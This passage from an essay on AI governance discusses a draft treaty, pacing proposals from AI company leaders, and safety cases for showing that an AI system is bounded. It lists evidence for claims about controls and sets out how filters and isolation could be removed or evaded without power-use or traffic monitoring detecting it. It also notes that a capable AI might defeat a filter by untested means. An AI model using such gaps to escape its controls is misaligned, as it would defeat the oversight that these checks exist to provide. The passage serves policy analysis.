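Part of the treaty's reasoning is already out of date. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that running existing models did not seem likely to advance superintelligence much, so monitoring could concentrate on training. By October 2026, OpenAI's agents were completing many research tasks without help. Scher and colleagues had already written that models this capable would require controls on use as well, which would be more invasive. Narrow interfaces could be one such control. For example, governments might let people run a strong existing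 model to prove theorems but not to do AI research.

Scher and colleagues call their thresholds best guesses and acknowledge that the political will for the treaty does not exist. They suggest building up to the treaty in stages, starting with measures that make AI development more transparent.

### The proposals of November 2026

The heads of two leading AI companies made less restrictive proposals on 30 November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic outlined a law for the developers of the most advanced models. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

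Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8.

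Neither proposal appears to have separate rules for narrow systems, though both would affect them less. Amodei's law is aimed at frontier developers, so it probably wouldn't cover a laboratory that made only weather models. The waiting period is most like a bounded system because it temporarily keeps a general model away from one kind of work, but it would not limit the model's other uses.

A limit based on perplexity would exempt narrow models almost by accident. A protein model does not predict ordinary text, and a model trained only on formal proofs would predict it badly, however many theorems it could prove. A general model would get the same score behind a proof checker as it would with full internet access. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected more broadly in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable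 and is easy to game. Such a limit would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, the kind of training in which Gwern expects agents to do best.

### How an inspector could tell that a system is bounded

Any exemption for bounded systems needs a way to check that a system really is bounded. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, adapt the method to AI. They distinguish claims about controls around a system from claims about the system itself. The evidence they call for includes inspection of the mechanism, formal proofs and deliberate attempts to defeat the limit. For a research system, an inspector might ask for the following:

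| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Actuation: it cannot command equipment | A wiring plan, an inspection of the room and failed attempts to send a command |
| Access: it cannot reach the internet or outside data | Missing network hardware, connection records and failed attempts to get data in or out |
| Tools: it can run only approved programs | The code that enforces the list, preferably with a proof, and tests with programs not on the list |
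| Form of output: it can return only proofs | The code of the filter and attempts to pass other text through it |
| Knowledge: it has not learned a certain subject | The training data, tests on the subject and attempts to teach it the subject |
| Goals: it starts no tasks and keeps no aims between sessions | Proof that operators wipe its memory, long behavioural tests and study of its internals |

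The last claim is the hardest to support because a system's aims are hard to determine. The claim about knowledge is easier to check, at least for new models, because the draft treaty would already give inspectors all the training data for any run above 10²² FLOP.

Aguirre wants a safety guarantee to include a probability and a reason to believe it. Tests can provide such a guarantee for some claims. If testers make 1,000 independent attempts to get past a filter and all fail, they can be 95% confident that such attempts succeed less than about 0.3% of the time. This estimate applies only to attempts like theirs, and a very capable AI might try something they had not thought of.

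A safety case can also go out of date. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and found that at most a tenth linked their safety claims to monitoring of the system in use. This matters most for claims about controls, which hold only if nobody modifies the system or steals the model. The owner of a general model behind a proof checker can turn it into an unrestricted agent in minutes by deleting the filter or plugging in a network cable.

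A narrow model has no hidden general abilities to unlock. Its owner could train it further, as researchers did with Evo 2 using data on human viruses, but that takes data, computing and time, and making the model general would take far more of each. Inspectors might therefore visit the owner of a narrow model only occasionally, while they would have to watch a general model's interface continuously.

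The monitoring in the draft treaty is continuous, but most of it would not detect this change. Inspectors would measure power and network traffic to tell whether chips were training a model or running one. They might also slow the connections between chips, which hinders training much more than use. Removing a general model's filter requires no further training, so the model's power use and the traffic between its chips could stay much the same. To detect the change, inspectors would also have to check the software that controls what leaves the model and where it goes.
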